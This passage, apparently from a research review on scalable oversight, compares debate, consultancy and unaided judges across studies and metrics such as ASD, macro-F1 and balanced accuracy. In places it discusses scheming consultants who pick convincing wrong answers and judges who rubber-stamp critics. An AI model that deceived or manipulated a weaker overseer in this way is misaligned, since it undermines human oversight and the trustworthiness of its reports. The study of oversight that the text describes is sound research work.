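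The argument depends on the truth being more convincing. In a reply, Khan, the first author of the study that measured consultancy at 54%, doubted that this holds when the judge hears only one side. Someone could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either argument alone. In a debate, the judge has to choose between them. If a wrong answer is more convincing, a scheming consultant can pick it every time, whereas a randomly assigned consultant would defend the correct answer half the time.

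Kenton and colleagues tested open roles in their 2024 study but did no training. They reused their existing transcripts. For open consultancy, they kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant model, Gemini Pro 1.5, would have given on its own. For open debate, they used the ordinary debates and called the debater defending the model's preferred answer the protagonist. The other debater still had to defend the opposite answer. Gemini's preferred answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text-only questions without one and 71% of the questions with images.

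Judges were at least as accurate overall with open consultancy as with open debate. They were more accurate with consultancy on the hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, weaker judges did better with consultancy, and the strongest did about as well with either. But Kenton and colleagues found a difference when they separated the questions by whether the model had chosen the correct answer. Open consultants convinced judges about equally well whether they were right or wrong. With open debate, judges were somewhat less accurate than with open consultancy when the model's chosen answer was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong.

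A protocol can have lower overall accuracy than another and still catch more errors. In a hypothetical example, the stronger model answers 88 of 100 questions correctly. With consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. With debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted (of 88) | Wrong answers rejected (of 12) | Judge accuracy |
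|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 79.2 | 1.2 | 80.4% |
| Open debate | 70.4 | 6.0 | 76.4% |

Consultancy scores four points higher than debate, but debate catches five times as many errors. A supervisor who never consulted a judge would score 88%, higher than either.

Commenting on Kenton and colleagues' results, Roger wasn't surprised that open consultancy failed when the consultant was wrong. Roger described it as a way to extract what a model believes rather than to catch its errors, which would make it useful for models that usually know the answer better than their supervisors but might not report it honestly. Nobody had tested whether a consultant trained to be convincing would argue for what it believes or for whatever the judge would accept most easily. Roger's comments also led the researchers to find an error in their filtering. They had used the weak judge's preferred answers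 instead of the consultant's to decide which consultancies counted as open, which made open consultancy look worse than it was.

### Which roles should an experiment use?

A researcher who had worked on the original consultancy experiments defended random assignment in the discussion below *Open consultancy*. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can get 90% by accepting every answer, which leaves any protocol little room to show a benefit. Random assignment makes the model argue for the right answer only half the time, so any accuracy above 50% comes from information the judge got from the procedure. The researcher didn't think anyone should use random consultancy to answer real questions, and argued that open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger accepted random assignment as a way of debugging debate, but in a paper about how best to use an expert that can't be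 trusted, Roger would compare debate with the best alternative available.

Open roles are closer to deployment and to ordinary RLHF, which doesn't tell a model which side to take. But they give few chances to test whether the judge notices a wrong choice, because current models mostly choose correctly. With 128 questions per task and 88% correct choices, each task has only about 15 wrong ones.

Assigned roles give experimenters as many wrong answers as they want and show what happens when a capable model defends a falsehood. But an assigned falsehood may be easier to detect than a real error. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse when the consultant argued for a wrong answer it had chosen than for one it had been assigned. They suggest that models choose wrong answers mainly on difficult questions, while random assignment spreads wrong answers over easy questions too. Assigned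 consultancy may therefore exaggerate how often a model is wrong and understate how hard its mistakes are to spot. It is safest to run both assigned and open-role consultancy, and to report the open-role results separately for right and wrong choices.

### Measuring what the speaker gains by telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, avoid the choice of roles by measuring something other than judge accuracy. They object that a protocol with no oversight can score well on judge accuracy. In their example, OpenTrust, the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In a quick test on grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score over 90%, higher than most oversight protocols with a weak judge.

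They propose the agent score difference (ASD), which compares how well a speaker does with the truth and with a falsehood:

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a speaker has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the speaker has argued for that one in a separate run. If these are 80% and 60%, the ASD is log(0.8) − log(0.6) ≈ 0.29. They needn't add up to 100%, because they come from different conversations. Under OpenTrust both are 100%, so the ASD is zero and the speaker has no reason to be honest.

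This measure doesn't depend on how often the speaker lies, so there is no need to assume that it lies half the time or to rely on current models behaving well. It also makes the unaided judge a meaningful baseline, in which the speaker's reward depends on whether it agrees with what the judge already thinks, much as in supervised learning from the judge's own labels. When both debaters speak at the same time, ASD and judge accuracy measure essentially the same thing, so switching to ASD mostly affects consultancy.

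Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 of the mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and several stronger models as speakers, some of which could use a calculator. For these results they used a version of the measure without logarithms, which equals twice the difference between the two probabilities and so has a maximum of 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
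| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28–0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37–1.42 |

Debate beats consultancy by about 1.0 or more, but it beats the judge alone by less than 0.2. In the simultaneous debates, the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 85%, up from 81% with no help. Comparing debate only with consultancy would have made this modest gain look much larger.

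Letting the judge question the consultant seems to have worked much worse than showing the judge a single argument. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had different instructions from the other speakers, so the questions may not be the only cause. Either way, the strength of consultancy as a baseline can change a lot with details that have nothing to do with debate.

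ASD relies on models arguing for a falsehood as well as a truly deceptive model would, and current models may not be very good at this. It is also an average, so a protocol could have a high ASD and still reward a few disastrous lies.

### Debate against double consultancy in 2026

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used both double consultancy and an unaided judge as controls, with speakers who defended their own answers. The researchers gave very difficult multiple-choice questions to two pairs of strong models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, and kept the 620 cases in which exactly one model in the pair was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were both much weaker.

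Their main interest was their own protocol, disagreement resolution. In each of up to five turns, the two models looked for the specific point behind their disagreement, and either could switch to the other's answer. In debate, each had to keep its original answer.

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
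| The stronger consultant's own answer | 64.6% |

Debate did almost eight points worse than double consultancy overall, and did worse in eight of the twelve combinations of models, judges and question sets. Arnesen and colleagues, by contrast, found a small advantage for debate. The difference may be because the speakers here had no debate training and nothing was hidden from the judge. The judge also had different instructions in the two conditions, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of debate.

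Disagreement resolution scored higher than debate, but the judge contributed little to the result. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. This makes the protocol close to OpenTrust with two models instead of one. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are trying to find the truth, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model could undermine both their protocol and debate. On average, a supervisor would have done slightly better by always accepting the stronger consultant's original answer, although in a real case they might not know which consultant was stronger.

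One consultant in each pair was right about 65% of the time, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the main comparison on a subset where each consultant was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. They ran this check only on those two protocols, so it doesn't show whether double consultancy would have kept its lead over debate.

The unaided judge is a misleading control in this study. It had to choose from all the options and scored 19.6%. The judge of a debate scored 49.2%, but it was given the two answers the stronger models had chosen, one of which was always correct. Choosing between those two at random would give 50%, so the 30-point gain may have come entirely from seeing the two answers rather than from the arguments for them.

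## Does the judge gain from the arguments or from seeing a stronger model's answer?

In the study by Jiang and colleagues, seeing two strong models' answers may have been enough to raise the judge's score by 30 points. This can happen in any protocol that shows the judge a stronger model's work. Elasky and Nakasako call the effect "answer provision", because a judge who sees a strong model's solution can score higher than when answering alone, even if every argument is useless. Experimenters can measure it with a no-transcript condition, in which the judge sees the stronger model's answers but none of its arguments.

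### How much a bare solution helps

Suppose a judge can solve 40 of 100 problems and a stronger model can solve 75. If the judge sees the model's solutions and accepts them all, 75 of its verdicts will be right. Its score rises by 35 points without it reading any arguments. It can do even better by catching some of the 25 wrong solutions, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

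The rise can be even larger in practice. In the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. When it saw Gemini 3.1 Pro's finished grids without any explanation, it correctly classified 76% of them as right or wrong. Much of this difference comes from the change of task. Guessing a whole grid correctly is nearly impossible, but labelling grids "right" or "wrong" at random would be correct half the time, and accepting every grid would have been correct 62.5% of the time. To find out whether arguments help, experimenters need to compare a judge who sees a debate with one who sees only the solution, not with the judge's unaided answer.

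### Removing the speeches

Elasky and Nakasako made this comparison in a study published in February 2026. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. The tasks were ARC-AGI puzzles and BigCodeBench+, the researchers' cleaned-up version of a set of Python programming tasks with automatic tests. The judged models wrote their own solutions, so none had to defend an assigned answer. A judge that saw two solutions could accept both or reject both.

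They tested seven formats. In debate, either two proposers defended rival solutions or one proposer defended a solution against a critic. Consultancy had the same one or two proposers, but they didn't respond to anyone. In the no-transcript conditions, the judge saw one or two solutions and nothing else. In the seventh format, the judge solved the task alone.

Removing all the speeches left the judge's accuracy the same or improved it in nearly every condition. On the programming tasks, judges were significantly more accurate with no transcript than with either form of debate. On ARC-AGI, they did as well with no transcript as with the best of the other formats. Elasky and Nakasako concluded that the entire benefit over the unaided judge came from seeing the stronger model's answer.

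Debate also did badly against consultancy. The researchers compared the two on both sets of tasks, with both model families, with one or two proposers, and with one or four drafts of each speech. Of these 16 comparisons, debate lost 11, tied four and won one. The win came on ARC-AGI, with the GPT-5 models, one proposer and four drafts. Choosing the best of four drafts raised the judge's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% with debate, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. The researchers took this as a hint that training the debaters might help.

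The worst results came from two GPT-5 proposers debating programming tasks. The judge's false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 30% with no transcript, 39% with consultancy and 90% with debate. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate. Consultancy changed 4.6% of the verdicts the judge gave with no transcript. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse.

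Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that at least one must be right. Both GPT-5 proposers were right in 82% of the programming rounds, so rounds with two wrong solutions were uncommon, but those are the rounds in which a supervisor most needs to catch an error.

### Faulty tests in the programming tasks

Some of the solutions labelled wrong may have been right. Before the February study, the researchers had found 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous specifications. In May, they and Goyal reported that a more thorough review of the original benchmark had flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks.

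The specification for one task calls for a series of values over a range of dates, including both the first and last dates. The range from 1 to 10 January therefore covers ten days, but a program must return nine values to pass the test. Two debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted both, but both failed the test. These would count as false positives in the experiment, although the judge had read the specification sensibly.

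Errors of this kind accumulate in the rounds where both solutions fail. If strong models solve most tasks, many of those they all seem to fail may have broken tests. Elasky and colleagues now attribute the 90% false positive rate to problems in the specifications and tests. Those problems can't fully explain it, because consultancy was scored with the same tests and had a rate of 39%. Debaters would also have to be better than consultants at convincing the judge that a sensible program is sensible, in which case some of debate's "errors" were correct verdicts. Rescoring the February debates with repaired tests could settle this. The doubt applies less to the no-transcript result, because that result also held on ARC-AGI, where each puzzle has one exact answer.

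### Arguments that only make the judge more accepting

An argument can make a judge more likely to accept an answer without making it better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, using 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. They kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the accompanying explanation.

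Judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when they saw an ordinary justification. The justification also led them to reject fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. These two changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect. Generic filler text didn't make judges more accepting, so they were responding to the support for the answer and not just to the presence of an explanation. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without.

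The consultancies that Elasky and colleagues ran in May show the same trade-off. When Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6's ARC-AGI-2 grids alone, 21.0% of all verdicts were wrongful rejections and 16.0% were wrongful acceptances. When Opus 4.6 also defended its grids, wrongful rejections fell to 2.5% and wrongful acceptances rose to 27.7%.

### Better results with a critic

Results were much more favourable to debate in the May study by Elasky and colleagues, in which a critic could agree or disagree with a proposer's solution. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The last column gives debate's gain over consultancy in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

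| Task | Speakers (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |

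The three large gains are statistically significant. The other two results are consistent with no effect, though the study would probably have missed a gain smaller than three to five points.

On the three pairings with gains, debate helped mainly by leading the judge to accept fewer wrong solutions. Wrongful acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all verdicts, while wrongful rejections stayed roughly flat. Elasky and colleagues consider wrongful acceptance the more important error to fix, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches a model that bad reasoning is acceptable. Even with debate, Qwen3.5-35B still accepted about a third of the wrong programs, and Opus 4.5 accepted nearly half of the wrong grids.

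The gain on the larger Qwen pairing depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example itself and find a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution. Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions and also tried a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, on the same transcripts. The table shows the judge's macro-F1.

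| Judge and prompt | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

With the simpler prompt, debate's gain over consultancy with the 35B judge falls from 14.0 to 7.3 points, almost entirely because consultancy improves. So about half of the original gain came from instructions that made the judge worse at assessing a solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure. The only other pairing they reran with a simpler prompt was gpt-oss, and debate still had no benefit there. They did not test whether the large gains on ARC-AGI-2 also shrink with a simpler prompt.

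### Comparing debate with the solution alone

These gains are measured against consultancy, which can itself mislead a judge. The May study also had a no-transcript condition, which it calls opening-only consultancy. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reported macro-F1 scores for all the formats and added three pairings on olympiad-style mathematics problems.

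| Task and speakers | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming, gpt-oss-120B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
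| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On the three pairings that had gains in May, debate beats the bare solution by 15 to 19 points. Seeing an answer can't explain this gap, because the judge sees a solution in both conditions. The proposer's defence doesn't explain it either, since in consultancy it adds at most five points on these pairings and nothing on the Opus pairing.

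The mathematics results are weaker evidence for debate than the comparison with consultancy suggests, because consultancy lowers the judge's score below what it is with the solution alone. With gpt-oss, debate beats consultancy by about six points but does no better than the solution alone. With Qwen3.5-122B, debate beats consultancy by 15.5 points but the solution alone by only about five. The June post counts both pairings among the five, out of eight, on which debate helps.

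The critic's opening provides almost all of the benefit, so leaving out the rebuttals saves money and loses little of the benefit. On the Opus pairing, a full debate cost about $1.55 per task, and a debate with only the critic's opening cost $0.76.

### When does the critic help?

In the May study, debate helped on only three pairings, even though all five of the speakers' models were better at checking solutions than at writing them. They solved 60–74% of the tasks but classified 76–91% of solutions correctly. This result counts against the first explanation Elasky and colleagues considered, that a critic might help whenever its model has this common advantage.

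They propose two conditions instead, and both have to hold:

- **The critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone.** They compare the macro-F1 of the critic's agree/disagree decisions with that of a judge who sees only the solution. The critic was clearly better on the three pairings with gains. It was slightly worse than the judge on the gpt-oss pairing, and only 0.7 points better on the smaller Qwen pairing.
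- **The judge checks what the critic claims.** A judge may trace the code or test the critic's example, or may simply summarize what the critic wrote. The researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts for signs of independent checking. On the pairings with gains, judges checked in 91–100% of their correct verdicts when a critic took part. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

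A programming problem from the gpt-oss pairing shows what can go wrong when the judge doesn't check. The proposer's program worked for every positive number but printed 4 instead of 1 for zero. The critic pointed out that it failed on zero. The judge then wrote a table of test results, in which it claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. The program had no such rule, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

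The study can't show that both conditions matter, because they held together on three of the five pairings and failed together on the other two. A judge who copied a better critic without checking anything would also improve. To test whether checking is necessary, researchers would need a pairing with a better critic and a judge who doesn't check. The conditions may also reflect the models' general ability, since both failures involved weaker models. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis, but they suggest that before using debate to label solutions, a developer could measure the critic's advantage on a small sample with known answers.

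### Does the judge check the critic or copy it?

If the judge mostly copies the critic, the gains belong to a stronger classifier and not to debate. Several results point this way. On all three pairings with gains, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic was within three points of the critic's own. The shares of wrong verdicts were close too:

| Pairing | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Critic's own decision |
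|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, programming | 19.5% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 19.2% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 30.3% | 19.3% | 21.9% |

A supervisor who skipped the judge and used the critic's decision would have done about as well. The test with a stronger judge may be more informative. Replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B one raised the score on solutions alone from 0.661 to 0.801, but with the critic's opening, both judges scored about 0.85. If judges combined the critic's reasons with their own ability, the stronger judge should have done better. Copying the critic would produce a constant score, but the result could also mean that the critic and both judges failed on the same hard problems.

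In the June post, Elasky and colleagues accept much of this interpretation. They write that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping", despite instructions to check the solution for itself. Their evidence is the judge's recall, the share of solutions of a given kind that it identifies correctly. On the larger Qwen pairing, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. A judge that copied every one of the critic's decisions would have scored 1 and 0, so this one rejected some of the critic's errors. The critic's errors also tend to fall on harder problems, where the judge would do worse anyway.

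In at least one case, the judge did better than the critic's decision. The problem was to build a tree of *n* points with a given total, and the proposer's program accepted totals as low as *n* when the true minimum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge accepted the program. After the debate, it worked out the correct minimum, tried an impossible total that the program would accept, and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues present this as a success for the critic, but the full transcript shows that the critic officially agreed with the proposer. The critic found the mistake while drafting a speech, but kept defending the program because its instructions forbade a change of position, and it left this reasoning in the text. The judge probably saw it. If so, the judge used the critic's reasoning to overrule the critic's decision, but could do so only because reasoning that was meant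 to be private appeared in the transcript.

### What a verdict-only control would show

An experimenter could test how far the judge copies the critic's verdict rather than checking its reasons by showing the judge the solution and only one word from the critic, "agree" or "disagree". On the larger Qwen programming pairing, the judge scores 0.66 with the solution alone and 0.85 with the critic's opening. Any gain over 0.66 with the one-word verdict would come from the verdict itself, and the remaining gain up to 0.85 would come from the critic's reasons.

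None of the protocols in the May paper show the judge the critic's verdict without its reasons. The closest is the debate without rebuttals, but the stance the judge sees there includes the critic's reasoning. In the tree problem, for instance, the critic's stance contains five worked test cases. The extra experiments in the appendices change the judge, the prompt or the number of consultants, and they don't separate the verdict from the reasons either.

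*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how different parts of an AI assistant's output affect people checking factual sentences written by Gemini. The assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Ten versions showed people different parts of this output. The experiment focused on sentences where the assistant had low confidence. On these, the assistant was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. Showing people the assistant's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. Search results and quoted evidence helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong, though this benefit faded as people gained practice.

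A debate experiment could likewise show some judges only the critic's verdict and others only its counterexample. It could also reverse the critic's verdict on a random sample of solutions and count how often the judge follows the reversed verdict. This would test copying directly, because the reversals would affect easy and hard problems alike.

Copying matters when the critic might be dishonest, which is the situation debate is meant for, but it isn't a problem for someone who only wants better labels and has a reliable critic. Elasky and colleagues' critics had no incentive to mislead the judge. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments said the design looked less like adversarial debate than like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judging model with some extra help. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format isn't adversarial and plan to study both adversarial and non-adversarial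 formats under training.

### How macro-F1 can favour debate

The same commenter questioned the use of macro-F1, which Elasky and colleagues had chosen because accuracy can reward a judge for always agreeing. About 61% of the solutions on the Opus pairing were correct, so a judge who accepted every one would be about 61% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

To calculate macro-F1, one first computes an F1 score for each kind of solution:

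F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for wrong solutions. In the score for correct solutions, a hit is a correct solution that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong one that it accepts, and a miss is a correct one that it rejects. In the score for wrong solutions, a hit is a wrong solution that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct one that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong one that it accepts.

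Macro-F1 also depends on how often the judge says "correct", even if the judge is guessing. Suppose two judges guess at random on 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, and one says "correct" half the time while the other says it 90% of the time.

| | Says "correct" 50% of the time | Says "correct" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted (of 50) | 25 | 45 |
| Wrong solutions rejected (of 50) | 25 | 5 |
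| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| F1, correct solutions | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| F1, wrong solutions | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Neither judge has any information about the correct answers, but their scores differ by about ten points. Consultancy tends to make judges more agreeable, so macro-F1 could make debate look better than it is.

A better measure for this purpose is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. Both guessers get 50%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges, along with an equivalent measure called Youden's J:

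J = share of correct solutions accepted − share of wrong solutions accepted

J is 0 for any random guesser and 1 for a perfect judge. It is also the factor by which a judge shrinks the measured difference between two models' success rates. If a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, J is 0.5, and a true difference of ten points will appear as five. Macro-F1 doesn't have this property, and it changes with the proportion of correct solutions in the test set.

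The error rates in the May study suggest that debate did more than make judges less agreeable. Wrongful acceptances fell while wrongful rejections stayed roughly flat, and a judge who had only become less agreeable would have rejected more correct solutions too. In their reply to the commenter, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random guessing would score at the rates at which their judges actually said "correct". On the larger Qwen programming pairing, these rates were 79.0% with debate and 86.4% with consultancy, which would produce a difference of only about one point in macro-F1, compared with the observed 14. They also reported other measures:

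| Pairing | Gain in accuracy | Gain in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Puzzles, Opus 4.6 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-122B | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B | +5.0 | +5.8 |

All five gains are significant on both measures, so the choice of metric doesn't explain the main result, but it can exaggerate a gain. On mathematics with Qwen3.5-122B, debate's advantage over consultancy is 15.5 points in macro-F1, 6.3 in balanced accuracy and 2.5 in accuracy.

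### Why the February and May results differ

Elasky and colleagues changed several things between the two studies:

| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | BigCodeBench+ | CodeContests+ |
| Puzzles | ARC-AGI | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Judges | GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-35B, gpt-oss-20B, Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.5 |
| Debate format | Two proposers, or proposer and critic | Proposer and critic |
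| Main measure | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |

The change of measure can't explain the reversal, because accuracy also rose on the three pairings with gains in May.

The change of format explains part of the difference between the February and May results. The researchers dropped debates between two proposers, the format that produced the 90% false positive rate, after realizing that speakers have little reason to engage with each other when the judge assesses each one's answer separately. But those debates account for only six of the 11 losses to consultancy in February. The other five came from debates with a proposer and a critic, the format that did well in May.

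The remaining possible explanations are the tasks and the models. The February programming tasks had unreliable tests, and the GPT-5 proposers solved most of the tasks, which left the judge few errors to catch. The February judges may also have been too weak to use a critic. Qwen3-4B judged in both studies, with different speakers, and debate didn't help it on programming in either. Running the May models on the February tasks, or the February models on the May tasks, would show which change mattered more.

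## How do the judge's own knowledge and skill affect the result?

Qwen3-4B may have gained nothing from debate because it was too weak a judge to use the help. A very capable judge might also gain nothing, because it already knows the answers. Whether debate seems to work can therefore depend on which judge the experimenter picked. The judge's own knowledge can also produce gains that experimenters could mistake for successful oversight.

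### How a judge's knowledge can pass for oversight

In the sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trial's conversations in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on the MMLU exam questions, participants were significantly less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one turn with the model. They suggest that some of the gain may have come from participants simply giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

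Suppose a person faces 100 questions with four options each. They know 40 of the answers and guess the other 60.

| | Correct of the 40 the person knows | Correct of the other 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Model alone | 30 | 36 | 66 |
| Person follows the rule | 40 | 36 | 76 |

These invented totals are close to the real ones (57%, 66% and 75%), although the person in the example never evaluates the model's output. The gain over the model comes entirely from ten questions that the person could answer and the model couldn't. It would disappear if the model could answer every question the person can.

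The reanalysis shows why an experimenter needs to know what the judge could have answered alone, but it doesn't prove that participants followed this rule. They may have talked longer about harder questions, which would also link long conversations to wrong answers.

### Four judges on the same tasks

In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with direct question answering on five "closed" tasks, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The tasks covered exam questions, grade-school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and very difficult science.

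| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think that only the results from the two mid-strength judges are very informative about oversight. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no stronger model to oversee. They suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn anything valuable from a debate. They conclude that debate helps slightly or not at all on these tasks.

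Excluding Gemini Pro 1.5 is easier to justify than excluding Gemma 7B, because Gemini Pro 1.5 was the same model as the debaters and an experimenter could rule out such a judge before seeing any results. Gemma 7B was the weakest judge on other measures too, but the main evidence that it was too weak for debate is that debate didn't help it. People overseeing a far more capable model might also be too weak for debate to help them, so Gemma 7B's result could matter more than the small gain for GPT-3.5. The evidence for that gain is also weak, since its p-value rises to about 0.15 when multiplied by four, a simple correction for having tested four judges.

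Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the comparison is unfair to debate. Developers train language models largely to answer questions, and choose between training methods using benchmarks of direct question answering. Judging a debate is less familiar, so a judge may do it worse even if the debate contains useful information. Some of their other results fit this explanation. Judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more with debate than with other protocols. Asking them to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because they relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters', which was better. But showing judges six worked examples didn't significantly help, so if they lack practice, a few examples aren't enough. Kenton and colleagues propose training judges on debates and running the same comparison with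 people.

### Asking the same judge before and after

To measure what people knew without help, Khan and colleagues had to use a separate set of questions. Carro and colleagues instead recorded each judge's opinion immediately before the debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics. With human judges, the procedure was:

1. The judge chose between two general claims, such as whether or not anyone had developed reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues called judges "grounded" if they chose correctly and "erroneous" if they didn't.
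2. The judge chose between two specific statements on the same topic and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. One pair concerned American policy in the 1970s: either the country banned supersonic passenger flights, or it funded research and then gave up on the idea.
3. The judge read a three-round debate about those statements, or questioned a consultant for three rounds.
4. The judge chose again and gave a new confidence.

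The two groups were roughly equal in size, and where they weren't, the researchers randomly removed responses from the larger one. With this balance, debate could both correct mistaken judges and mislead correct ones. An average can hide these effects if they cancel out.

Measuring the same person twice also removes differences between people from the comparison, so a smaller sample can detect a given gain. But the first question may change the second answer. Someone who has just committed to a statement may defend it, or may reconsider without any help because they were asked again. A separate group that answers only once avoids both problems. The consultancy group in this study is a partial control, because those judges also answered twice.

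### Human judges in the 2026 study

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. The main comparison used 92 judges of debates and 80 of consultancies.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Initially wrong, then corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Initially right, then misled | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
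| Mean confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The gain with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons). Consultants changed more judges' minds than debaters did, but about equally toward right and wrong answers. Judges became much more confident after consultancy but no more accurate.

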